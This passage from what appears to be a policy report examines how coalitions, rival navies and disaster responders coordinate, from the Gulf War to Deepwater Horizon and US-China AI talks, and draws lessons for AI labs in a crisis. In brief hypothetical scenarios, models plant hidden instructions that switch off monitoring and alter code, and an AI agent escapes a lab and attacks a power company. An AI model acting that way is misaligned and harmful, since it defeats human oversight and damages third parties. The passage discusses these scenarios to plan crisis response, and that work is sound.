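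Nearer the front, the coalition relied on liaison officers, who work inside another organisation to pass information and explain intentions in both directions. American teams worked with allied units down to the level of the battalion, usually several hundred soldiers. They brought their own radios and arranged artillery and air support for their hosts. Many officers who had trained Arab units before the war stayed with them during the fighting. The Department of Defense considered this network the coalition's best, and sometimes only, complete communications system. Commanders also drew boundaries to keep forces that spoke different languages out of each other's way, so even this close coalition used a good deal of deconfliction.

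The coalition stated its shared intent briefly, as six objectives in the combined plan for the offensive: to destroy Iraq's ability to wage war, win control of the air, cut Iraqi supply lines, destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capability, destroy its elite Republican Guard, and "liberate Kuwait City with Arab forces". The last objective set both an end state and a political limit. It gave Arab governments a role they could defend at home, and it required the Americans to let Arab forces enter the city first.

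Central Command started planning an offensive alone in August. The British joined in late October, and the other partners formally took part only in December, after the United Nations had authorised force. The two sides had agreed that both must discuss and approve any operation, so the partners could object, but most of them were working from an American draft.

Practice made planning faster. The first combined plan, for the defence of Saudi Arabia, took almost four months, while the more complicated plan for the ground offensive took four weeks. Translation into Arabic was the slowest part, because only experienced officers could convey the commanders' intentions accurately. Schwarzkopf and Khalid therefore kept only the most essential guidance. Labs and governments that use different technical and legal terms might have the same problem, which is another reason to keep a statement of shared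 intent to half a page.

Partners still sometimes made their own decisions. Syria announced at the end of December that it would not take part in any offensive. To reassure the anxious Egyptians, American planners promised them extra equipment for breaking through Iraqi defences and the support of a US cavalry division. Syria changed its mind just before the ground war and received a role in the rear. The French and Saudis had to refer any important matter to their political leaders. The British insisted on leaving the Marines to join the main attack, so the Americans had to find the Marines another armoured brigade.

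More than 2,700 aircraft from ten countries flew about 112,000 missions without a mid-air collision or an air-to-air attack on a friendly aircraft. The coalition controlled this traffic through a daily "air tasking order", a name that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls somewhat misleading because liaison cells first asked each country what it could contribute. The Department of Defense, which reported this record, was assessing its own war and had reasons to praise its partners, but mid-air collisions would have been hard to hide.

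Wilson (2005), a US naval officer, is less impressed. *The Unsolved Mystery of Coalition Command and Control* describes the divided command as a weakness that Iraq tried to exploit by appealing to its "Muslim brothers" and firing missiles at Israel. If Israel had retaliated, the Arab members might have left. The coalition held together, but the ground war lasted only about a hundred hours, and the arrangement never had to survive a defeat. The United States also supplied most of the troops and communications. The Arab forces generally followed Central Command's lead without formally accepting its authority, so the coalition worked more like one with a lead nation than its official structure implied.

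### Pristina airfield, June 1999

The chain of command was much clearer when NATO entered Kosovo in June 1999, after its air campaign against Serbia. The American general Wesley Clark was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and the British lieutenant general Mike Jackson led the ground troops under him. Russia had opposed the air campaign and wanted a part in the peacekeeping. About two hundred Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and reached the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO did.

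Clark ordered Jackson to act against the Russians. Wilson says the order was to make them withdraw, while other accounts say it was to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. Jackson refused, and later recalled telling Clark that he was not going to start a third world war for him. The British government supported Jackson, the American government did not insist, and the Russians eventually joined the peacekeeping under a negotiated agreement.

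Wilson presents this as an example of coalition members bypassing a commander to appeal to their own governments, and as a breach of unity of command whether or not Jackson was right. Jackson did not need an appeal clause like the one at Beauvais, because Britain had never given up full command of its officers. A shared purpose did not help much. Both generals wanted NATO to take control of Kosovo, but they disagreed about how much risk of a fight with Russia this was worth. A statement of intent that gives only a purpose and an end state leaves that question open, so labs might need to agree in advance on how much risk each may take or impose on others.

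Many people would now say that Jackson was right. If so, national control protected NATO from a mistake by its own commander, and an exit from a shared plan can be a safeguard as well as a weakness. But an easy exit is much safer when whoever uses it does less as a result. Jackson's refusal held his troops back, whereas leaving an AI agreement would often mean doing more. A lab that refused the ten-day suspension, for example, would let its models carry on.

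### Caveats in Kosovo, East Timor and Afghanistan

Jackson's objection came as a surprise in the middle of a crisis. A government that issues a caveat objects in advance, so commanders can at least plan around it. The Department of the Army tells planners to account for every caveat when they assign missions, and notes that commanders have the most freedom where national interests overlap.

Even well-known caveats can hamper a coalition. NATO divided Kosovo into national sectors, and according to Wilson several governments, most notably the American one, withdrew permission for their troops to operate across the boundaries. The commander could not reinforce one country's sector with another country's troops. The Australian-led force that arrived in East Timor in 1999 to restore order needed soldiers for security work, but Davis reports that several countries sent troops equipped for humanitarian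 work, and others had to take on more than their share of the danger.

Afghanistan had both problems on a larger scale. About fifty countries contributed to NATO's force there, and governments imposed dozens of restrictions on where their soldiers could go and what they could do. Germany, for example, kept most of its troops in the relatively quiet north, while American, British, Canadian, Danish and Dutch soldiers did much of the fighting in the south. An American-led force also operated there under a separate command, and critics cite this arrangement as an argument for one commander.

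In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman found that the way each country is governed explains much of why some governments restricted their troops more than others. In a coalition government, such as Germany's, several parties have to approve a deployment, and the most reluctant party often agrees only if the troops are restricted. Presidents and single-party governments have fewer people to satisfy, so their restrictions depend more on the views and experience of whoever is in charge, and can change when the leader changes. Denmark's coalition governments were among the exceptions and imposed few limits.

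On this account, many caveats come from domestic political bargaining, so better arguments from commanders in the field may not remove them. Labs might be similar. A lab that needs the consent of its board, a major investor and a ministry may promise less than one run by a single founder, but the founder's promise may be easier to reverse. It would help the other parties to know which kind of promise they had.

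### What made the successes possible

In 1918 and 1991, the allies agreed on a purpose concrete enough that everyone could tell whether they were achieving it. The American general RisCassi (1993), in *Principles for Coalition Warfare*, calls agreement on strategy the foundation of coalition action. The strategy has to be specific enough to shape a campaign and broad enough to include what each country can do. RisCassi adds that countries rarely join a coalition with identical views of the ends, and Saudi Arabia and the United States did not in 1991. They shared some aims and were willing to leave the others out of the plan.

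The allies also shared information regularly. Foch was entitled to information before he had the authority to direct operations, and the Gulf commanders met daily although neither side could overrule the other. Both coalitions let someone make the initial proposal. Foch proposed where reserves should go, and the Americans drafted the plan in the Gulf. National commanders kept enough control of their own troops that cooperating did not look like giving up command.

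The allies in these cases had already worked together or had time to prepare. The British and French reached the Doullens agreement after only five days of crisis, but they had been fighting together since 1914. The Gulf coalition had about five months to prepare, and many of its members had trained together in NATO or in joint exercises. Labs that waited for an emergency before building their own C3IC would have neither the experience of working together nor the time to prepare.

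The allies had also chosen to join forces against an enemy that threatened or alarmed all of them. Haig, the British commander in 1918, had nothing to gain from his partner's failure, and neither did Porter at Vicksburg, whereas a lab can gain when a competitor fails. Navies that are not allies have coordinated on narrower tasks, such as patrols against pirates, but they also had little to gain from each other's failure.

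Coalitions can usually manage without a reluctant member. When Syria refused to attack, the planners moved other units, and the offensive could still succeed. But in the ten-day suspension, a caveat that let one lab keep using its newest models to write code would defeat the plan.

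## Can rival states coordinate without trusting each other?

In December 2008, naval officers from several countries began meeting in Bahrain to discuss Somali pirates, who had hijacked 42 ships that year. The meetings, called Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE), drew officers from an American-led coalition, the European Union and NATO, and from countries that had sent ships on their own, including China, India, Japan and Russia. Nobody there could give orders to everyone else, and some of these navies spent much of their time preparing to fight one another.

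### Pirates off Somalia

From February 2009, merchant ships crossing the Gulf of Aden, between Somalia and Yemen, had a recommended transit corridor about 490 nautical miles long, with a lane for each direction. Warships from the Western-led forces patrolled sections of it. Slower merchant ships set off earlier, so that fast and slow ships would pass through the most dangerous stretch together and at night, when pirates found it harder to attack.

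China, India, Japan and Russia mostly escorted convoys instead. At first each navy chose its own sailing dates, so two convoys might leave close together and a merchant ship that missed both could face a long wait. In early 2012 China, India and Japan adopted a shared timetable. One navy announced its dates for the next few months, the others spaced theirs around them, and the three took turns going first. India and China had fought a war over their border and still disputed it, but the timetable required little trust. If a navy failed to turn up, everyone would know, and the harm would be limited to some delayed or unprotected merchant ships.

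Between meetings, the warships could exchange sightings and positions through Mercury, an unclassified internet chat system run by the EU. They did not have to share secret intelligence or accept another country's orders. Spacing out convoys so that more ships get protection goes beyond the deconfliction in SHADE's name and is a modest form of unity of effort.

It is harder to tell how much this achieved. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from ships, published these figures for Somali pirates:

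| Year | Attacks, including failed ones | Ships hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 111 | 42 |
| 2009 | 217 | 47 |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 |

By 2015 the Bureau counted no attacks. But attacks had roughly doubled in SHADE's first year and stayed high for two more, so the meetings can't fully explain the decline.

Armed guards are the main alternative explanation for the steep fall in Somali piracy. Shipowners hired many more of them in 2011 and 2012, just before and during the fall, and pirates are not known to have hijacked any ship carrying guards in those years. Crews also learned to sail faster, string razor wire along the rails and lock themselves in a strongroom until help came. Courts in many countries jailed pirates, EU forces raided a pirate base on the shore in 2012, and some Somali authorities turned against the gangs.

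The best evidence that the patrols worked comes from the Gulf of Aden. Attacks there fell from 117 in 2009 to 53 in 2010, before armed guards were common, while Somali attacks elsewhere rose from about 100 to 166. The navies had probably made the corridor safer and driven many of the pirates into the open ocean, which was far too large to patrol. Guards and better precautions then produced much of the remaining decline in attacks. Shipowners could take those measures without coordinating with anyone, as a lab can when it improves its own filters.

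### Agreements to keep out of each other's way

The American and Soviet navies had no common enemy such as pirates. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft followed each other closely, sometimes aimed weapons at each other and occasionally collided. An American destroyer scraped against Soviet warships on two consecutive days in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea in 1968 after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Either government might have mistaken an accident for the start of a war.

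In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Their ships would follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, keep clear of each other's formations and stop simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at each other. Ships would use agreed signals to announce what they were about to do, and the governments would give several days' notice of exercises that might endanger others. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both sides met annually to review them. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side built or where those ships sailed.

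Historians generally consider the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement a success. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. Each navy had a selfish reason to comply, since its own sailors were at risk, and could usually see within minutes whether the other was complying. Submerged submarines were much harder to see, and the agreement didn't cover them.

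American and Russian officers made a similar arrangement over Syria in October 2015, soon after Russia began bombing there. They agreed on rules for keeping their aircraft apart and opened a telephone line between an American-run air operations centre in Qatar and a Russian air base in Syria. They later used such calls to keep ground forces apart too. Both countries opposed Islamic State, but Russia also supported the Syrian government and the United States supported some of its opponents. American officials said they were not sharing intelligence or choosing targets with Russia. Twice in 2017, when the two sides most needed the line, Russia announced that it was suspending it in protest at American military action.

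The line between American and Russian officers was open on the night of 7 February 2018, but it did not prevent a battle. Several hundred pro-government fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a base near Khasham, in eastern Syria, where American special forces were working with a Kurdish-led militia. American officers had seen the force gathering and called their Russian counterparts before, during and after the attack. The Russian command replied that the attackers were not its people. American aircraft and artillery then struck the attackers for about three hours. Estimates of the dead range from dozens to about 300, and no Americans died.

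The call could not stop men whom the Russian command would not acknowledge and perhaps did not fully control. But it may have prevented something worse, because the Americans learned from the Russian answer that they could fire without attacking Russia's regular army, and Moscow could treat the dead as private citizens. A phone line between governments is much less useful when neither government will take responsibility for the source of the danger, which could easily be an AI company or a model that anyone can download.

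### Why the pirates were easier

| | Somali piracy | Incidents at Sea | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a common nuisance? | Yes, and no government was protecting it | Only the risk of accidents | Islamic State, but the two sides backed opposing forces |
| Could each side see what the other did? | Yes, including planned convoy dates | Usually, except for submarines | Aircraft yes, the control of hired fighters no |
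| What could go wrong if the other side cheated? | Merchant ships would wait longer or be hijacked | A collision might lead to war | Soldiers could die and territory change hands |
| What did they manage? | Some joint effort | Avoidance | Avoidance, with a serious failure |

Rivals can act together against a common nuisance, but without one they can only promise to stay out of each other's way. They need less trust when they can see what the other side does, such as whether a ship sails on the day promised. Low stakes limit the harm from misjudging a partner. Agreements to stay out of each other's way can survive higher stakes, as they did in the Cold War, because each side gives up so little.

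The campaign against piracy also didn't depend on every country taking part, because each extra warship protected a few more merchant ships whatever the other navies did. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who turns up alone gets nothing. Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the navies off Somalia also had United Nations resolutions authorising their campaign. But the cases are a reason to ask what exactly Washington and Beijing would have to do together in an AI crisis, and whether either could see the other doing it.

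### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American president changed, and Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

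Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The Gulf War allies had also left disputed aims out of their plan.

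Less than a week later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text had "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The difference is probably only one of vocabulary, since SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred term, which his administration uses for AI in general. But officials will want a common definition when they have to decide quickly whether a fault is serious enough to report.

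The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter if an AI incident looked like a military attack. But crisis communications work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

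*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said the AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. Exchanging methods would go a little beyond deconfliction, but neither side has publicly promised to stop or slow anything down if it receives an alert.

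A week after the speech, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this in private. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina shares this worry, but she considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow measures, such as joint or parallel exercises and agreed terminology.

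Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American lab and damages a Chinese power company's computers, and an American official calls Beijing to explain that it was an accident. The call would help, because silence would look worse. But an attacker would give the same explanation, and the Chinese official would have little way to check it. During Cold War encounters at sea, the Soviet navy could at least see the American ship, whereas the Chinese official can't inspect the lab.

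Regular contact before a crisis might help officials judge such a call, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking. They may develop one through trade talks. The two countries' trade negotiators meet fairly often and now coordinate most AI issues, according to Fudan University, citing Reuters. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could then interrupt work on safety. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed several levels of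 agreement with China, but so far the official channel is a way to pass on warnings.

### Would a government have anything to report?

A government can pass on a warning only after it hears about the incident, so the channel also depends on how each country handles AI emergencies at home. China has started to plan for them. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. That may be reading a lot into one item on a list, but they also cite what Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership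 body, in April 2025: that China should establish systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning and responding to emergencies.

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued a guide that applies the same phases to AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and it recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A Chinese company that follows the guide should know how serious an incident is and what to do next.

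However, the guide is for companies that provide AI services. Zhang and colleagues find that China's current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development are still underdeveloped. They recommend that regulators make developers commit in advance to specific precautions they will take if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. In the ten-day suspension, the worst version of the fault is in the labs' unreleased models, where China's current rules are weakest.

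Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information available through August.

| What the assessors looked for | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared standards | More than half |
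| Emergency coordination, recovery and review after an incident | About 40% |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

Many of these governments can therefore watch for trouble and attend international meetings, but few have a settled way for companies to report an incident or for officials to tell another country about it. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and Chinese institutions did most of the writing, although the contributors came from many countries. The assessors counted only arrangements that governments had made public, so they may have missed secret ones, and an arrangement that looks stable may still fail in an emergency. The cut-off also came before the September agreement between the United States and China. The percentages are rough, but it is plausible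 that exercises are rarer than meetings, since they cost more and expose mistakes.

In the ten-day suspension, the US agency could use the new channel to warn the Chinese ministry about the fault, which might stop the ministry from treating the hidden text as American sabotage. Engineers from both countries might even divide up the search of the open-source software, as the navies divided up the convoys, since the code is public and anyone can check a repair. The suspension itself is much harder to coordinate because it concerns unreleased models that neither government can watch from outside.

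## How do agencies and companies share control of a disaster response?

Within one country, the law can make up for some of the trust that is missing between rival states. The United States has a standard way for agencies and companies to run an emergency response together, and the company responsible for an oil spill takes part in the response.

### How Unified Command works

American emergency services organise most responses through the Incident Command System, which grew out of efforts to fight California wildfires in the 1970s. One incident commander sets the objectives, and four sections handle operations, planning, supplies and money. When several organisations have legal responsibility for the same incident, a Unified Command of their senior people replaces the single commander.

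The National Response Team's *Unified Command Technical Assistance Document* (2007), written by the federal agencies that plan for oil and chemical spills, sets out who should join a unified command. An organisation should have legal responsibility for the incident, responsibility for an affected area, authority over a major part of the response, and resources to contribute, although local governments can join with little or no money. It must have someone available day and night who can commit its staff and funds. The group should be as small as possible, and everyone else works through a liaison officer. For an oil spill, the group usually consists of a federal coordinator, a state coordinator, the local emergency commander and a representative of the company responsible.

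The commanders start with a short private meeting. Each explains what their organisation can offer and what its limits are, including political ones, much as governments declare caveats in a military coalition. The National Response Team expects some commanders to be thinking about business survival, their public image or the risk of prosecution. The commanders then agree on priorities, a single list of measurable objectives, a broad strategy and a spokesperson. They can argue in the meeting but should all give the same message afterwards.

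Before each work period, which typically lasts 12 or 24 hours, a planning chief turns the objectives into one action plan. The Unified Command approves the plan, and a single operations chief, usually from the agency with the largest legal role, directs the work. A firefighter therefore never has to choose between orders from four commanders. *Unified Command (Continued)*, a training page from the federal disaster agency FEMA, says that Unified Command "maintains unity of command", but this means only that each employee has one supervisor. The commanders keep authority over their own people and equipment.

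If the members can't agree, they normally defer to the one with primary jurisdiction over the issue, and they can refer harder questions to a regional team of agencies. Oil spills have a stronger tie-breaker, the federal coordinator, who always keeps the power to direct the response. The copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still included that rule in February 2026. Members probably reach consensus more easily when they know who will decide if they fail.

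### BP's place in the Deepwater Horizon response

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the well, 5,000 feet below the surface, until 15 July. Under a law that Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989, BP had to pay for the clean-up and help carry it out under federal direction.

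At the end of April, Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, became the first National Incident Commander for an oil spill. In an interview quoted in CBS News' *How BP Incident Commander Thad Allen Manages Disasters*, Allen later described the job as "creating unity of effort rather than unity of command", which he considered much more complex than commanding.

Allen had authority over BP. He issued 17 directives to the company, according to his account in the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010). But that authority came with his Coast Guard post, and when he left the post in May, the Secretary of Homeland Security had to delegate it to him again. He had no such authority over governors or Cabinet members.

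In practice, BP had more control than this suggests. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper from President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes BP employees working throughout the response, with some Coast Guard members reporting to them. BP also ran the underwater robots and controlled access to the wellhead. The Coast Guard knew how to collect oil from the surface but had little expertise in closing a well a mile underwater, and some of its officers said they had been more like observers during BP's first attempts.

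The government found almost no blowout experts within its own ranks, so it eventually turned to other oil companies. It also sent a team of scientists under Steven Chu, the Secretary of Energy. At first the team only advised BP, but by June BP was seeking the team's approval before sending plans to Allen. The scientists had no formal place in the Unified Command, and they worked 15 floors away from other officials in BP's Houston offices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*. One official who spent more than two months there said he never dealt with the team from the national laboratories.

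### How much oil was leaking?

BP and the public both wanted the leak to stop, but they had different interests in measuring it. BP faced a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 if a court found gross negligence. At the lower rate, a leak of 62,000 barrels a day rather than 5,000 could add $57 million a day to the penalty.

| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
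|---|---|---|
| 24 April | BP and the Coast Guard | Up to 1,000 |
| 28 April | A government scientist | 5,000 |
| 1 May | Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer, from a map of the slick | 26,500 |
| 19 May | Steven Wereley, an engineer, from videos of the leaks | About 50,000 |
| 27 May | The government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| 2 August | Government scientific teams | 62,000 at first, 53,000 by the end |

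Another draft by the commission's staff, *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, traces the early figures. The estimate of 1,000 apparently came from BP without supporting documents. The figure of 5,000 came from a one-page note by a government scientist, who judged by eye how fast oil was leaving the broken pipe and left out a second leak. He called it a very rough estimate and meant it as a warning that 1,000 was far too low, but it remained the official figure for a month.

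On 12 May, BP released a thirty-second video of the main leak. Within a day, three outside scientists produced much higher estimates of the flow, and BP replied that nobody could measure it accurately. Allen set up the Flow Rate Technical Group to provide an independent figure, but its first estimate was still too low. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010), that estimate was the only range that fitted all three of the group's methods, though one method also allowed for higher rates.

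The August estimate in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* implied a total of 4.9 million barrels. In 2015 a federal judge put the total at 4 million, which still averages about 46,000 barrels a day.

The American financial regulator, the SEC (2012), alleged that BP repeated the official figure of 5,000 barrels a day to investors when its internal data suggested the flow could be as high as 146,000. BP paid $525 million to settle the case. It also pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had told a member of Congress about the flow, according to a company statement in Offshore Energy's *BP Pleads Guilty for Deepwater Horizon Accident*.

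It is less clear how much the low estimates harmed the response. Coast Guard officers told the commission's staff that they had always planned for the worst case. But the government appointed a national commander only after the estimate rose from 1,000 to 5,000, so a better figure might have brought help sooner. The low estimates also made people less willing to believe the government, just when it needed governors and local officials to accept its lead.

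### Officials who departed from the plan

Governors on the Gulf coast knew how to respond to hurricanes under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, which has states lead the response and the federal government support them. For oil spills, the National Contingency Plan instead puts a federal officer in charge. Louisiana's designated coordinator joined the Unified Command at the start, but after about eleven days Governor Bobby Jindal took over the role himself. Nobody else could then speak for the state, so decisions had to wait for his office. The other four Gulf governors also appointed themselves coordinator at some point.

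State officials had signed the regional plans, but more senior people had often not helped write them. When a Coast Guard officer showed one state official his signature on a plan, the official reportedly said, "I didn't sign that." The officer took him to mean that nobody had properly explained the plan. The same thing could happen in AI if a lab's policy staff negotiated a crisis agreement that its chief executive first read during a crisis.

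The worst quarrels were over boom, the floating barrier that keeps oil away from a shore. Residents could see boom but not the ships skimming oil far out at sea, so every state and parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) wanted more of it. BP gave $25 million to each of four states in early May, and smaller sums to parishes, without going through the Unified Command. Some of them spent the money on boom, which left responders less boom to send where it was most useful. Responders laid some boom where currents made it useless, because they had instructions to "keep the parishes happy". In July, when the Coast Guard wanted to move equipment before a storm, some parishes issued orders against the move, and local officials threatened to arrest the crews.

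Federal leaders departed from the plan too. A regional team of agencies was supposed to decide on the use of dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency took over those decisions. At a press conference, a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner", and the Secretary of Homeland Security immediately contradicted her. Coast Guard officers normally talked about polluters this way, but to many politicians and voters it sounded like giving in to the company.

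Allen called all this the "political and social nullification" of the plan. He thought the plan was sound and blamed unfamiliarity with it. But he had led the response, and the commission's staff put more of the blame on the planning. The plan for the Gulf gave local officials no role, although some sections included instructions to consult them. Nobody below state level took part in a 2002 exercise that simulated a blowout about 80 miles from the site of the real one. Cabinet members did not join another large exercise in March 2010, a month before the explosion.

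Relations improved after the Coast Guard sent senior liaison officers to the parishes in late May. A daily telephone call with the governors also helped, and Allen changed some tactics because of what they told him. A decade later, in the National Academies' *Offshore Situation Room* (2021), he said that everyone with a stake in such a response had to produce it together. This required trust and a few basic principles that all could accept, which is close to shared intent.

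### When a lab is in BP's position

A lab that causes an AI incident will probably know more about it than anyone else, because it will have the model, the records of what the model did, and the staff who built it. A government that excluded the lab would lose those people when it most needed them, just as the US government would have lost BP's engineers and robots if it had excluded BP from the Deepwater Horizon response. The lab would also want to stop a fault that was damaging its own systems.

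But a lab might be less eager to establish when the fault began, how far it had spread and who had ignored earlier warnings, because the answers could bring lawsuits, fines or a ban on its next model. The oil spill suggests that the lab should have a large role in the repair but that someone else should measure the damage, with direct access to the evidence from the first day. The lab's own estimate is still useful early on, but officials should say where it came from and let outsiders check it.

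Outsiders might find this harder than they did in the Gulf. Satellites could photograph the slick, and three scientists needed only a short video to show that the official figure was too low. In the ten-day suspension, nobody outside Lab A can see how often its newest models hide instructions unless Lab A shares its records. Other oil companies could lend experts without learning much about BP's future products, but Lab A would have good commercial reasons to keep out Lab B's engineers, who could probably understand its models quickly.

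Allen considered asking an independent person, with no duty to BP's shareholders, to represent the company and approve its spending. He later withdrew the idea because he thought the existing system could work if people understood it. An independent representative might reassure the public but would still depend on the company's engineers for information.

A Unified Command for the suspension would also have no equivalent of the federal coordinator. The members could still share objectives and a daily plan, but no one could make the final decision if Lab B refused to stop.

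### Two military commands after Hurricane Katrina

Allen also found it unclear whether the National Guard should work under federal or state control during the spill. Its members are part-time soldiers who normally answer to their state's governor, while regular troops answer to the president. This split in command had also caused serious trouble after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005.

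After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 50,000 National Guard members from around the country went to the Gulf coast under the control of governors. Some 20,000 regular troops served separately under Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who reported to the president through a federal headquarters. A White House review the following year found that the lack of an integrated command had made communication and coordination worse. But there was a legal reason to keep the forces apart. Federal law generally bars regular troops from police work, which Guard members under a governor may do.

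A few days after the storm, the White House proposed making Honoré a dual-status commander in Louisiana, who would lead both forces and answer to Governor Kathleen Blanco for the Guard and to the president for the regular troops. The United States had already used dual-status commanders at planned events in 2004, including a summit in Georgia. But Blanco received the proposal during an emergency, from a government she was publicly criticising. It looked to her like an attempt to take control, and she refused.

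To settle the terms before a disaster, the Defense Department and a council of governors had agreed by early 2011 on the *Joint Action Plan for Developing Unity of Effort*. Congress then made a dual-status commander, one officer who leads both federal and state forces, the usual choice when both respond to a disaster. The president and the governor must both consent. The two chains of command stay legally separate, and the officer gives each force only the orders that its own chain allows. If the president and the governor disagree, the officer has to go back to both, because neither can overrule the other through this arrangement.

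New York and New Jersey used dual-status commanders after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. In each state, one person coordinated the federal and state forces, although some federal units still worked outside that person's control. A single trusted coordinator might help labs in a similar way, without giving one lab authority over another. But a president and a governor have the same constitution and their soldiers train to the same standards, while an American lab and a Chinese ministry share nothing comparable.

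### Who leads after a cyberattack?

American policy on cyber incidents divides the work among agencies instead of putting one of them in charge. In July 2016, President Obama issued PPD-41, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) on such incidents. One of its principles is "unity of governmental effort". Agencies have different powers and skills, so the first to learn of an incident must quickly tell the others that need to know.

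In a significant incident, the Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, leads the investigation and the pursuit of the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security leads efforts to help victims protect and repair their systems, and the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence work. An attacked company deals with its own customers, finances and legal duties.

The agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can also include companies, state governments and foreign partners. The group forms when the National Security Council's senior committees or its cyber group order it, or when two of the agencies that normally take part request it. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless it agrees otherwise. The group therefore resembles Unified Command, except that no member can settle every dispute. In March 2021, after hackers exploited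 flaws in Microsoft's email servers, the White House invited private companies into such a group for the first time.

PPD-41 was still the basis of federal planning in December 2024, when the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a draft update of the national response plan built on it. The directive's status in late 2026 is less certain, because a president can replace a directive without Congress and does not always publish the change.

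The directive covers some AI incidents, although it does not mention AI. It defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that endangers computers, the systems they control or the information they hold. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, would qualify, and so would an AI agent breaking into a power company. The hidden instructions in the ten-day suspension probably would too, because they switch off monitoring and alter code. A model helping someone design a biological weapon might not qualify if no computer system was in danger.

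Even if an AI incident meets the directive's definition, the roles the directive assigns may not suit it. The Justice Department leads the investigation because a foreign state may be behind a serious attack, but an AI incident may have no attacker. The directive also treats the affected company mainly as a victim, whereas oil spill law treats the company that caused the spill as the responsible party. A lab whose model escaped could be both. Federal responders generally let the affected company decide when to notify other companies and the public. Under that practice, Lab A would decide when its rivals heard about the fault in the ten-day suspension.

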